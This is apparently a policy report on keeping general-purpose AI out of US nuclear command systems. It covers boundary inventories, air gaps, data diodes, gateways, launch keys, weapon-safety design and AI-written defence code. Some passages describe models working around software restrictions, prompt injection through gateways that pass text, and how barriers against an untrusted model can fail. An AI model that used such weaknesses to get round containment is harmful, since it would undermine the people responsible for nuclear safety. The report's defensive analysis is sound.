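Public counts of American NC3 systems range from about 100 to 250, mostly because they cover different things. Shanahan's figure of more than 100 is for the Air Force alone, while the larger figures cover all the services and commands. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gave an estimate of 204 in May. The Service raised it to 250 in August and kept that number in January 2026. The Pentagon is unlikely to have added 46 systems in three months, so the change probably reflects a different way of counting. For example, a satellite constellation, its ground stations and the terminals that receive its signals could count as one system or dozens.

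The Pentagon's formal certification for nuclear command could serve as a boundary. It checks that a system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. Some systems have it, including the main missile-warning satellites. But Hays describes newer networks of many small satellites that may contribute to NC3 without being certified, and says they are arriving faster than officials can work out how certification would apply to them. There is also no obvious place to end a list of contributing systems, because tracking data useful for warning also comes from missile-defence radars in Japan, South Korea and Israel, from radars on Navy ships, and occasionally from a weather radar.

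### Satellites with two jobs

Many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. Acton (2019), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the intertwining of militaries' nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities "entanglement."

Missile-warning satellites in the US Space-Based Infrared System, for example, look for the heat of launches around the world, but they generally can't tell whether a missile is carrying a nuclear warhead. The same detection is therefore useful both to the officers who assess whether a nuclear attack has begun and to the crews who operate missile defences.

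Suppose a missile-defence office wants an AI model to clean up the satellites' data. If engineers install the model after the data has split into separate streams, only the missile-defence crews see its output. If they install it before the split, nuclear warning officers also receive data altered by the model, although nobody responsible for nuclear command asked for it. An inventory has to record where the streams divide, because a list of whole systems would not distinguish these cases.

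Communications are entangled too. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites have nuclear certification, but Hays notes that they have mostly carried conventional traffic. The sensors that detect nuclear explosions are mainly on GPS satellites.

Like Lin, Acton worries that attacks on shared systems in a conventional war could lead to nuclear escalation. In *Unraveling Entanglement* (2023), Snyder and Blanc of RAND call such concerns overstated. Their study, which Air Force Global Strike Command paid for, draws on Cold War records. The United States had a few systems that served only nuclear forces, such as rockets for transmitting orders, but commanders considered any system that could control nuclear forces available for that purpose. Snyder and Blanc found no evidence that officials had kept systems apart to avoid accidental escalation. They think some sharing is inevitable, and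 that the useful questions are how many systems to share, which ones, and how to arrange them.

The paper is about attacks on equipment and does not discuss AI, but the history it describes suggests that there was never a clean separation to restore. It recommends having many different systems that can do the same job, so that losing one matters less. That helps against a missile, but it would do little about a flaw in an AI model that runs in all of them.

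### The joint command network

The Pentagon plans to connect these systems further through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (formerly JADC2), a long-running effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services and with allies. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) devotes only one sentence to integrating nuclear command, promising to "collaborate and integrate" with NC3 "where appropriate". That wording leaves open where the boundary lies. Breaking Defense (2022) found the lack of detail unsurprising, since nearly everything about NC3 is highly classified.

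The rest of the strategy favours connecting systems. The Pentagon wants commanders to find and use data from every domain of warfare, with machines extracting much of it directly from sensors. This makes sense for conventional war, but it creates many more paths to trace in an inventory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General Cotton told a conference in 2024 that AI and data tools could help fuse nuclear and conventional operations. He also wanted research into the cascading risks AI could bring to nuclear decisions, so Strategic Command was at least aware of the problem.

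The network's design may also be too unsettled to map. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the network and measure progress. If the Pentagon could not yet measure that progress, it would have had trouble listing all the network's connections to NC3.

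In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Klare and Liang accept that nuclear and conventional command are inevitably entangled, because conventional forces support nuclear missions. To limit the damage this could cause, they suggest separating the systems inside the core that warn of an attack from those that authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and requiring a person to carry information between them. A fault in the warning software could not then pass directly into the launch system. The person might still carry a false report, and the handover would take some of the few minutes available. But this boundary would have far fewer crossings to monitor than one around everything that feeds the core.

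### Influence without a connection

Information reaches the core through people as well as cables, so even a complete map of the cables would miss some of it. This point is central to Shanahan's argument about adjacent systems.

A nuclear decision comes at the end of a long process. Before a president chooses anything, sensors, analysts and planners have already shaped the account of what is happening. Militaries are adding AI to much of what comes earlier, including intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning tools. Shanahan considers its spread into such systems "all but certain" without international limits, whatever governments decide about NC3 itself.

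Errors can build on one another. For example, a model examining satellite pictures might mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers. A second model infers from the number of launchers that the adversary is dispersing its forces, and a third moves the report to the top of the queue. Only the first model has misread anything. A general then briefs the president on the dispersal, and nobody present would think of the briefing as AI output.

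A president who didn't know about the models would have no particular reason to ask for the original pictures, and in a real crisis there might be no time to find out. Shanahan therefore wants studies that map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and wants senior civilian and military leaders to see the results. Analysts would also have to disclose their use of generative AI.

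This is a prediction about how large organizations will behave, and Shanahan gives no documented case. Bad intelligence reached leaders long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of the effects may not be very different. But many offices that used to make their mistakes separately may now rely on the same model. That seems reason enough to make the map, even though it will never be complete. Shanahan doubts that any current simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis, and expects the studies to need continual revision.

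### Forty-two systems upstream

An invented example shows how quickly such a map grows. The core system is the display on which warning officers see evidence of a possible attack. It has six feeders: infrared satellites, ground radars, nuclear explosion detectors, a catalogue of objects in orbit, a weather service and an intelligence summary. If each of these has six feeders of its own, there are 6 + 36 = 42 upstream systems within two steps. A third step would add another 216.

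Now suppose that just one of the 42, a translation tool, uses a general-purpose model, and that analysts use its output when they write the intelligence summary. A boundary around the display would contain no AI, and neither would one that also included the six direct feeders. Inspectors could truthfully certify either as free of AI while information from a model's translation of an intercepted message appeared on the display.

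The gap widens as AI spreads. If each upstream system had a 5% chance of adopting a general-purpose model in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, for the six direct feeders, and 1 − 0.95⁴², or about 88%, for all 42 systems. The 5% is made up, and real adoption would not be independent, because whole departments would buy the same product at once. Even so, the further upstream a team looks, the more likely it is to find a model.

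A wide boundary also has problems. If 200 core systems each had 42 upstream systems, with none shared, the inventory would need 8,400 entries for the upstream systems alone. These would include systems at weather offices, translation desks and mapping agencies. Keeping general-purpose AI out of all of them would mean keeping it out of a large part of the armed forces. Commanders would ask for exemptions, and would probably get so many that the rule no longer protected anything.

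Real systems share suppliers, which shortens the list but makes some entries much more important. If all six direct feeders used the same map database, the number of upstream systems would fall from 42 to 37. But an error in that database could then reach the display by six routes, and an officer might mistake it for agreement among six independent sources. The inventory therefore has to include shared suppliers.

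It would therefore be better to decide what belongs inside the core by asking how far the display would mislead people if a given feeder were wrong, and whether any independent source would contradict it. A feeder's distance from the core is a poor guide. The government might bring the map database inside the boundary, because so much depends on it. It might cut the translation tool off from the summary unless a linguist had checked the original message. And it might accept AI in the weather service, if a bad forecast could not make an empty sky look like an attack. An accepted risk should have a named owner and a review date, or people will forget that anyone accepted it.

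The person with the most reason to make these decisions may lack the power to enforce them. The head of Strategic Command has been the single operational commander for NC3 since a 2018 review, but intelligence agencies and conventional forces own many of the feeders. Cutting off a translation tool could mean persuading another organization to give up something it finds useful for the sake of a display its staff may never see.

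### Function, network or weapon

People also need to be able to apply the boundary to new equipment without repeating the whole analysis. There are three obvious ways to draw it.

| Boundary drawn by | What goes inside | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Nuclear weapons and the equipment that serves only them | Easy to see and count | Leaves out shared sensors and communications |
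| Network | Everything connected to the nuclear command networks | Engineers can inspect and enforce it | Leaves out information that people carry in |
| Function | Whatever helps to warn, decide, send orders or release weapons | Follows the danger most closely | Requires judgment, and tends to grow |

Defining the core by weapon fails when one weapon can do two jobs. *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* (Bahney and Péczeli, 2021) lists missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads among the main forms of intermingling, along with nuclear and conventional forces that share a location. If a bomber flies a conventional mission on Monday and stands nuclear alert on Friday, its planning software would have to move in and out of the core. Defining the core by weapon would also always exclude the warning satellites, because they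 do not belong to any weapon.

A network boundary is much easier to enforce, since a connection either exists or doesn't. But it would miss the translation tool if an analyst typed the translation into the summary by hand. It is also hard to apply where nuclear and conventional messages travel through the same satellite.

Defining the core by function would include both the satellite and the translation tool. But it is hard to decide where to stop, because official definitions extend to worldwide events. Functions also change in an emergency. During the Cold War, commanders planned to send orders in a nuclear war over any working radio. If they would do the same today, every military radio is potentially part of the core.

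A government would probably do best to define the core by function and enforce the boundary by network. Officials would work out which systems matter and why, and engineers would then identify which connections to remove or guard. A boundary defined by weapon could still be useful in public statements, because outsiders can understand it. It is uncertain how well any of this would work outside the United States. In a state that mixes nuclear and other systems more than the United States does, a network boundary might leave out more of the systems that matter.

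### Signs of a bad boundary

The clearest sign is an interface missing from the inventory. Technicians tracing a fault may find, for example, that a core system has been receiving data from an unlisted source. One such discovery may be a clerical error, but several suggest that the people who made the inventory worked from design documents and never examined the equipment.

Temporary connections can also become permanent. A contractor may need a link to move data from an old system to its replacement, and someone approves it for six weeks. Then the replacement runs late, the person who approved the link changes jobs, and other staff begin to rely on it. After two years nobody wants to remove it, because nobody is sure what would stop working. The United States is replacing much of its NC3 equipment while the old equipment stays in service, so many links like this will be needed. An expiry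 date does little unless the link closes automatically when nobody renews it.

Exercises can reveal a boundary that is too narrow. If officers under pressure keep turning to a chat service, a commercial satellite picture or a colleague's planning tool that is not in the inventory, that tool is part of how they make decisions. A boundary that is too wide tends to produce a growing number of exemptions that officials approve without reading. Software updates can add AI to a product that had none when the government bought it, so if the inventory has no new entries after a year, probably nobody has checked for changes.

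## Building technical barriers

Engineers can use an inventory to see which connections cross the boundary, but they still have to remove or guard each one. The easiest guard to add is a software permission, such as a setting that lets a program read a file but not change it. Permissions work only if the software enforcing them has no exploitable flaws, and AI models have become good at finding such flaws. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published reports of models taking harmful or unintended actions on real systems, often by working around restrictions. These reports are a good reason not to rely on software permissions alone.

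Stronger barriers rely on hardware, people, or having no connection. All of them still let something through, and most take time that officers may not have in a crisis.

### Air gaps

An air gap leaves an intruder no cable or radio link to use. A model on an office network can't query a database on the isolated side, and a model that somehow ran there couldn't send anything out. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an Air Force officer who says "nobody could hack in" to the launch centres and silos of America's Minuteman missiles. The officer calls them "off the grid" because in most situations they exchange no data with outside computers.

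Isolated computers can still be infected, because they need repairs, new data and software updates that someone has to bring in. In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, disclosed that an infected flash drive had carried a foreign intelligence agency's program into American military networks two years earlier. Someone had plugged the drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the program spread to both classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon spent more than a year cleaning up and banned removable drives for a time. Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, most likely because someone carried it in on portable equipment. By outside estimates it wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

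Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners call this kind of problem contamination. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* lists infected devices, vulnerable software updates and careless housekeeping among the causes, all of which can occur without a network connection to the outside world.

Old command equipment has far too little memory and processing power to run a large general-purpose model, even if someone carried a copy into the core by the same route. But a short program written by the model would fit easily. Small models already run on ordinary laptops, so this protection will weaken as the core gets newer computers.

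Auditors may find mundane signs of a leaking air gap, such as software on the isolated side that doesn't match the record of approved transfers, or a replacement part with a wireless adapter that nobody ordered. The NCSC's guidance gives the example of an unsecured radio link that is part of the network's edge even though it appears on no network diagram.

### One-way links

Some systems can't be completely isolated because the core needs outside data or someone outside needs data from the core. These systems can use a one-way link, or data diode, which usually has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but an administrator can undo that by mistakenly changing a setting, which can't happen with a diode.

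If the link points outwards, people and models outside can see data from the core but can't alter anything there. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cyber defence agency CISA and eight partner agencies, encourages a similar arrangement for power stations, dams and other industrial plants. The plant pushes data out for an AI system to use, and the AI gets no standing access back in.

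For example, a radar station might want a model to predict which of its cooling pumps will fail. A one-way link sends temperature and vibration readings to the model, the forecast comes back on paper, and a technician decides whether to order a part. The model may be wrong, but it can't change a setting on the radar. Secrecy is still at risk, since anyone who broke into the model's computer could learn something about how the radar operates. A model trained on the readings might also retain traces of them after the station had deleted its own copies.

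A one-way link into the core keeps its secrets in but still lets false or malicious data through. The NCSC advises against a common design in which a diode brings in untrusted data and software on the protected side tries to make it safe, because an attacker who exploited a flaw in that software would already be inside the barrier. At a minimum, it wants hardware to check the data's structure before the software handles it.

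The receiver on a one-way link can't confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat it or add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. If a warning sensor reports nothing, officers can't tell whether the sky is empty or the link is broken unless the sensor also sends a regular signal to show that it is working. Users will eventually want replies, and the obvious solution is to install a second diode pointing the other way. If ordinary software on the protected side then manages traffic in both directions, the two diodes together make a two-way connection. The NCSC calls this design an "anti-pattern", an engineer's term for a tempting solution that tends to make things worse. An inventory that lists the two diodes separately could easily miss the two-way connection.

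### Inspected gateways

Where data has to go both ways, engineers can build a gateway that examines everything passing between two networks, such as one that holds secret information and one that doesn't. Defence and intelligence organizations have long used such gateways, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) gives the basic principle, which is to block everything by default and pass only data that fits rules written beforehand.

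This works best for messages with a fixed format. A report on a flying object might consist of a time, a position, an altitude and a speed. The gateway can check that each is a number of the right length within a plausible range, and reject everything else. Such a message has very little room for hidden code. But if an AI model upstream has put the object 50 kilometres from its true position, the report is still well formed, and the gateway will pass it.

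Documents and pictures are much harder to inspect. There are many ways to hide data inside a valid file, and the Australian Signals Directorate says that a gateway for complex files can reduce hidden traffic but is unlikely to eliminate it. Language models add another problem because they can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. If the core contains no language model, a planted instruction can influence only the people who read it. Adding a language model to the core would therefore make every gateway that passes text more dangerous, even if the gateways didn't change.

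Gateways also have to fail safely. The Australian guidance calls for designs where losing one component doesn't expose the protected side, which in practice often means shutting off the flow. That is clearly right for an archive of secret documents. But if a gateway carries warning data, shutting it off would protect negative control while damaging positive control, because officers would stop receiving the data. Such a gateway needs a second route, preferably one that works differently.

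A system called a "gateway" may not have any of these protections. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), counts a traditional internet gateway as one form of transfer gateway. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that approval for one use doesn't carry over to another, because a new use can weaken a gateway that was adequate for the old one. A long and growing list of permitted message types is therefore a bad sign, especially if nobody removes any.

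### Dedicated hardware and fixed-function devices

Two programs on the same computer can affect each other even without a network connection, because they share its memory, processor and administrators. Dedicated hardware, meaning computers that do only the core's work, removes that overlap, but it has to include the maintenance equipment. The NCSC advises that the device used to manage a system should be trusted at least as much as the system itself, so a technician shouldn't service a launch computer with a laptop that also runs an AI assistant.

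Dedicated machines are expensive, and an officer with a separate screen for each network will probably ask for one screen that shows them all. The machines are also less independent than they seem, because two computers from the same factory can share a flaw even if they are kept in locked rooms a thousand kilometres apart.

A fixed-function device, such as a diode or a chip that checks the format of messages, goes further because it can do only what its makers built it to do. Nobody can load a model onto it, but fixing a design error means replacing the device, because a software update can't change it. Fixed-function devices therefore suit simple jobs that rarely change.

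CISA and its partners report that suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work, and they advise buyers to insist on being able to turn the AI off. That may be enough for a factory, but in the strategic core, an off switch in the settings menu is just another software permission. It would be safer to buy devices that can't run AI.

### Actions that software cannot perform

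The most familiar barrier of this kind is the launch key. According to Wiese, both members of a Minuteman crew have to operate launch controls at the same time to send what the Air Force calls a launch vote, and a launch takes votes from two crews. Even if a model controlled every computer in the launch centre, a launch would still require four people to operate controls by hand.

Whether a launch key can stop software from launching without a person depends on what the key is wired to. If turning the key physically completes a circuit that the launch needs, software cannot do the same thing. If turning it only sends a signal to a computer, software that could imitate the signal could bypass the person. A modernisation programme might replace the first kind of key with the second without changing how it looks or feels to the crew, so inspectors have to examine the wiring as well as the controls.

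Designers also have to examine every other route to a launch. Minuteman missiles can be set to accept commands by radio from an aircraft, in case the crews underground are dead or compromised. The radio route is good for positive control, but it needs to require a physical action of its own, because the keys underground don't protect it. Crews in different launch centres can also outvote one another, so a single stubborn or deceived crew can neither start a launch nor block a valid order.

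Keys are no help if the order itself rests on a false warning, which the crews have no means of checking.

### How weapon designers solved a similar problem

Nuclear weapon designers have worked on this sort of problem for longer than anyone else. They need a device that does nothing for decades, even in a fire or a plane crash, and then works when it receives a valid order. They use different equipment to prevent misuse than to prevent accidents.

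The best-known protection against misuse is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The United States developed it around 1960, partly because some of its weapons in Europe sat on allied aircraft guarded by little more than an American sentry. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Strategic missiles and bombers use a related method. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, their crews need a code that arrives from outside with the order.

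Unlock codes for missiles were not always much of an obstacle. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the panel for unlocking the missiles had to show eight zeros, that every crew knew this, and that the launch checklist told them to confirm it. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair responded by citing a 1973 technical manual that instructed crews to keep the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that an earlier note by Blair had confused permissive action links with separate "use control systems". That corrects the name of the lock, but either kind of lock gives little protection if everyone knows the code.

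The 1977 change followed from a decision to save money. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, wanted to employ fewer crews, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate. It removed the unlocking code from the launch centres and had it sent with the launch order instead, so crews could no longer unlock the missiles by themselves.

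Accidents needed a different solution. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its two bombs. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. Investigators later found that other bombs had flown with the same kind of switch in the armed position because of short circuits or human error.

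Engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for much of a weapon's non-nuclear equipment, then began to test how parts behaved in accidents. They found that some of their basic assumptions were wrong. In a fire, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and circuit boards could melt and make new connections. The engineers filled a room with burned circuit boards to convince their managers and visitors from the Pentagon.

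Nuclear weapon designers start by enclosing the parts that can set off a detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Energy can pass only through a strong link, a tough mechanical switch that opens the path when it receives a specific pattern of pulses. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. Modern weapons have two strong links. One responds to a signal that a person must enter and that the weapon does not store, and the other responds to the motion of a proper flight.

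But no barrier survives every fire, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that is designed to fail before the strong links do. For instance, it may contain a material that melts at a fairly low temperature. By the time a fire is hot enough to destroy the barrier, the weapon can no longer detonate.

The US requires that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. In an accident, the probability must not exceed one in a million. If all 3,700 or so American weapons exactly met the first limit, the chance of at least one such detonation during their lifetimes would be about four in a million. These limits are design requirements. There have been far too few accidents to measure the real rates, so engineers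 rely on computer models, tests of parts, and knowledge of how materials fail.

The second limit assumes that an accident has already happened. In the 1960s some offices calculated risk this way, while others also multiplied by the small chance of having an accident, which made a weapon look much safer. In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, required designers to use the first method.

Adoption was slow. Military officers worried that every extra switch was another part that could fail when they needed the weapon. In 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia's engineers began this work, only half of the stockpile had the new design.

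### What carries over to AI

Walske's rule is probably the most useful part of this history. Designers of the core could assume that a model outside it is already giving false answers or working for an enemy, and ask how likely that model is to cause a catastrophe from there. A safety case that depends on how often a general-purpose model will behave dangerously in a crisis is weak, because nobody knows that rate.

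The principle of leaving the code out of the device also applies to computers. A weapon that doesn't store its arming signal can't arm itself by accident. Likewise, a computer that doesn't store a launch code can't reveal one, whatever queries a model sends it, even if the model is far more capable than its designers expected.

The pulse pattern for a strong link is a poor guide for designing these barriers, because it protects only against accidents. Lightning is unlikely to produce the right pattern by chance, but a model or a hacker could look it up and send it, since it is usually not secret. A barrier against them needs a secret, a physical action or a missing connection.

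The probability limits don't work for models either. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a dangerous error less than once in a million uses, a government would need about three million realistic trials without one such error. Even then, the result would cover only situations like those in the trials, and an enemy would try to create different ones. A diode or a mechanical switch is simple enough for the methods that Weaver describes, so it makes more sense to set a probability limit for the barrier than for the model.

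Weapons also have an advantage over command systems because they are safe when broken, whereas a dead radio or a blank warning screen may be dangerous. Weaver thinks nuclear command could borrow more fail-safe features from weapon design as long as they don't hamper legitimate messages, but that condition is hard to meet.

In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggests that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the decision-maker to the crews who would fire. He argues that signals will travel in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and that a human operator won't be able to tell which. But his proposal would put AI inside the barrier, where neither an air gap nor a one-way link could contain it. If the AI chose a bad path, a valid order could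 be delayed or lost.

The closest equivalent to a weak link would be a device that disconnected the AI when something looked wrong, then followed fixed rules to send the message by every available route. CISA and its partners recommend a similar fallback in industry, from AI to traditional automation or manual control. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. But they warn that people who depend on AI lose the skills to work without it, so a fallback that crews seldom practise may not work well. And if fixed rules are good enough for the worst conditions of a nuclear war, the AI may add little the rest of the time.

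### The arithmetic of layers

Weapon designers combine several parts to achieve a failure rate of one in a million accidents, because it would be almost impossible to prove that a single part was that reliable. If two barriers each fail once in every 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. Weaver stresses that this calculation works only if the causes of failure are independent, and that independence gets harder to achieve as a system becomes more complicated.

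Even a small overlap in the causes of failure makes it much more likely that both barriers fail together. Suppose 5% of each barrier's failures are common-cause failures, for example because a technician installs the same faulty update on both. Shared causes then disable both barriers 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or 50 times in a million. The remaining failures are independent and coincide (0.95 × 0.001)² of the time, or about 0.9 times in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times the one in a million expected if all failures were independent.

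| Arrangement | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Two barriers, no shared causes | 1 |
| Two barriers, 5% shared | about 51 |
| Three barriers, the same 5% defeating all of them | about 50 |
| Two barriers, 1% shared | about 11 |
| Two barriers, each ten times more reliable, 5% shared | about 5 |

A third barrier barely helps here, because the shared cause defeats it too. Reducing the overlap from 5% to 1% helps much more. Making both barriers ten times more reliable also helps much more, but only under the table's assumption that shared failures become ten times rarer as well. In practice, shared failures may be the hardest to remove.

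The 5% is only an illustration, and the calculation treats failures as random. An intelligent attacker will look for a shared cause of failure and exploit it, so the real figure could be far worse than 51 in a million. The calculation is still a useful warning to look for shared causes. Two gateways may come from the same supplier, depend on the same administrator's password, or run code that the same AI model wrote.

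As with warning sensors, it is safer to combine barriers that work in different ways. A software flaw might defeat two gateways, but it can't reverse a diode or turn a key. Sandia National Laboratories requires the layers of a weapon's safety design to have independent causes of failure. It also wants independent assessors, with separate funding and management, to examine the design throughout the weapon's life. Otherwise a shared pressure, such as a deadline, might cause both the designers and the assessors to fail.

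### Whether to keep the old equipment

The age of much American command equipment is an accidental barrier. Until 2019, a system that helps send orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks and a computer from the 1970s. Wiese quotes an officer who says that most modern computers can't communicate with the Minuteman system because of its age, a barrier that the people who handle its codes call "protection through antiquity".

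Keeping old machines has some merit. They can't run a large model, and they are easier to understand than a modern computer with millions of lines of code. Hays warns that replacing analogue equipment with digital brings new vulnerabilities to cyberattack and electronic interference, as well as new problems with suppliers.

Most of an old system's protection comes from isolation and simplicity, and a new machine can have both. Age itself mainly makes a system harder to maintain and secure. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that spare parts for the floppy-disk system were hard to find. The NCSC advises operators to treat obsolete products as untrusted and never to use them for security controls, because their makers no longer fix flaws and few people still know how they work. Obscurity also protects less than it used to, since an AI model can read an old manual or an unfamiliar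 programming language in seconds.

Old equipment can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2008, a maintenance crew investigating a faulty sensor reading at a Minuteman silo in Wyoming found that there had been a fire five days earlier. A battery charger had leaked hydrogen, and the heat had destroyed cables leading to the missile. The warhead was undamaged. Officers who missed a fire for five days might also miss an intruder's device.

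Knowledge of why a barrier exists also fades over time, and an engineer who doesn't know why a cable is missing may install one. American laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s. According to Weaver, when engineers began work on a refurbished warhead in the mid-2000s, they had to work out why their predecessors had made particular safety choices.

The Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage in 2019 and kept the system off the internet. The same approach would suit much of the core. Engineers would replace the parts that are wearing out, keep the isolation, and record why the system is isolated where the next engineer will find it.

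## Keeping AI-made flaws out of software and maintenance

A core with no AI running in it can still depend on AI, because even an isolated computer runs code that somebody wrote elsewhere. As the United States replaces its old command equipment, engineers will install a lot of new code on isolated systems with official approval, and a general-purpose model may have written some of it. Models may also have helped to design the chips, test the updates or advise the technicians.

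### One update, from request to installation

Suppose a contractor has to update the software for the display that warning officers watch so that it can read reports from a new radar. The change may be only a few hundred lines long, but a general-purpose model could affect it at every stage.

| Stage | Where a model may enter | Flaw it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Summarising the radar's manual for the engineer who writes the requirements | A wrong unit or a missing case |
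| Programming | Writing or completing the code | Code that works normally and fails in a rare case |
| Borrowed components | Helping outside suppliers or volunteers write code that the display relies on | A mistake the contractor never sees |
| Building | Writing parts of the tools that turn code into a finished program | A program that differs from the code people reviewed |
| Testing | Writing the tests or the simulated radar data | Tests that repeat the programmer's mistake |
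| Review | Explaining the change to the person who approves it | Approval of something the reviewer misunderstood |
| Installation and repair | Drafting instructions or answering a technician's questions | A wrong setting that appears nowhere in the code |

Suppose the model misreads the manual, and the specification lists the radar's altitude readings in feet when they are in metres. A warhead at 100,000 metres, on the edge of space, would appear on the display at 100,000 feet, or about 30 kilometres, where research balloons fly. A programmer who follows the specification correctly will build this error into the program, and tests based on the same specification won't catch it.

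People make software errors too. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. But different people usually write the specification, the code and the tests, which gives them a chance to catch one another's errors. If they all consult the same model, they lose some of that protection.

Chips are harder to check than code. Generous and colleagues note that the major chip companies have changed their chip layout process to use AI. Much of this AI is special-purpose, and manufacturers test their designs heavily. But a government that buys a finished chip can't easily inspect it and can't correct its wiring with an update.

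Maintenance advice from an AI may leave no record. If a technician asks a chat assistant what a fault code means and changes a setting because of the answer, the maintenance log will probably list the technician but not the assistant. A rule against asking would help, as would an approved manual good enough that technicians don't need to ask.

### How much code AI already writes

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing (October 2026). The share has risen quickly across the industry. Lawfare put it at 25% of new code at Google at the end of 2024. *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026) reports that in April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20 to 30% for some of the company's code. These companies may be counting different things,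 and nobody can measure the share afterwards because a finished function looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Sandelin, an AI specialist at NATO's communications agency, argues that code written with AI tools is already in defence systems. A command system may run on Linux, a free operating system that depends on hundreds of components, many of them maintained by volunteers who use AI tools. The argument is convincing for new systems and for old ones that receive updates, but it doesn't apply to a program that nobody has changed since the 1980s.

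### AI at the weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have been quite open about using general-purpose models. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Los Alamos shares Venado with the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and one of its uses is to study how plutonium ages. According to a Vox article that van der Weij quotes, demand was overwhelming, and people became dependent on the model surprisingly fast.

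In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees these laboratories, announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the laboratories had designed with AI. It measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) says that developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the AI tools helped to design the vehicle's internal structure and choose where to put sensors and power connections, and that the vehicle is a demonstrator not meant for production.

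Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, adds in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the design program was a commercial frontier model running on air-gapped classified computers. Williams says that AI can help design and build warheads, but that decisions to use them belong to the president alone. This distinction is fair as a matter of authority, but an AI-made design flaw could still make a warhead fail, or make it less safe in an accident, even if no one consults an AI at the time.

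Simulation software deserves similar attention because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and now relies on simulations for much of the evidence that its warheads work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes AI agents that can build, run and troubleshoot supercomputer applications, with people checking the important decisions. If an agent left a subtle error in a weapons simulation, engineers might approve a faulty part or replace a sound one, though they can compare the results with old test data and laboratory experiments.

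AI use at the national laboratories is set to grow. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) sets a goal of faster work in "all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases", though it is a pitch for investment rather than a record of achievements. OpenAI promises its coding tool to about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). According to Dille's *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (2026), the Energy Department was already deploying agents across its laboratories by December 2026.

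None of these announcements describes a general-purpose model writing the software inside a deployed warhead, and there is no public evidence that one has. Public evidence also doesn't show how much AI-written code, if any, runs in American NC3. Even less is known about other nuclear-armed states.

### What the Pentagon requires

In September 2026, the Pentagon issued a general rule on software, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026). It covers national security systems and highly secret programmes, so it should apply to most NC3 software. It exempts research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use. It also binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover the weapons laboratories, which belong to the Energy Department.

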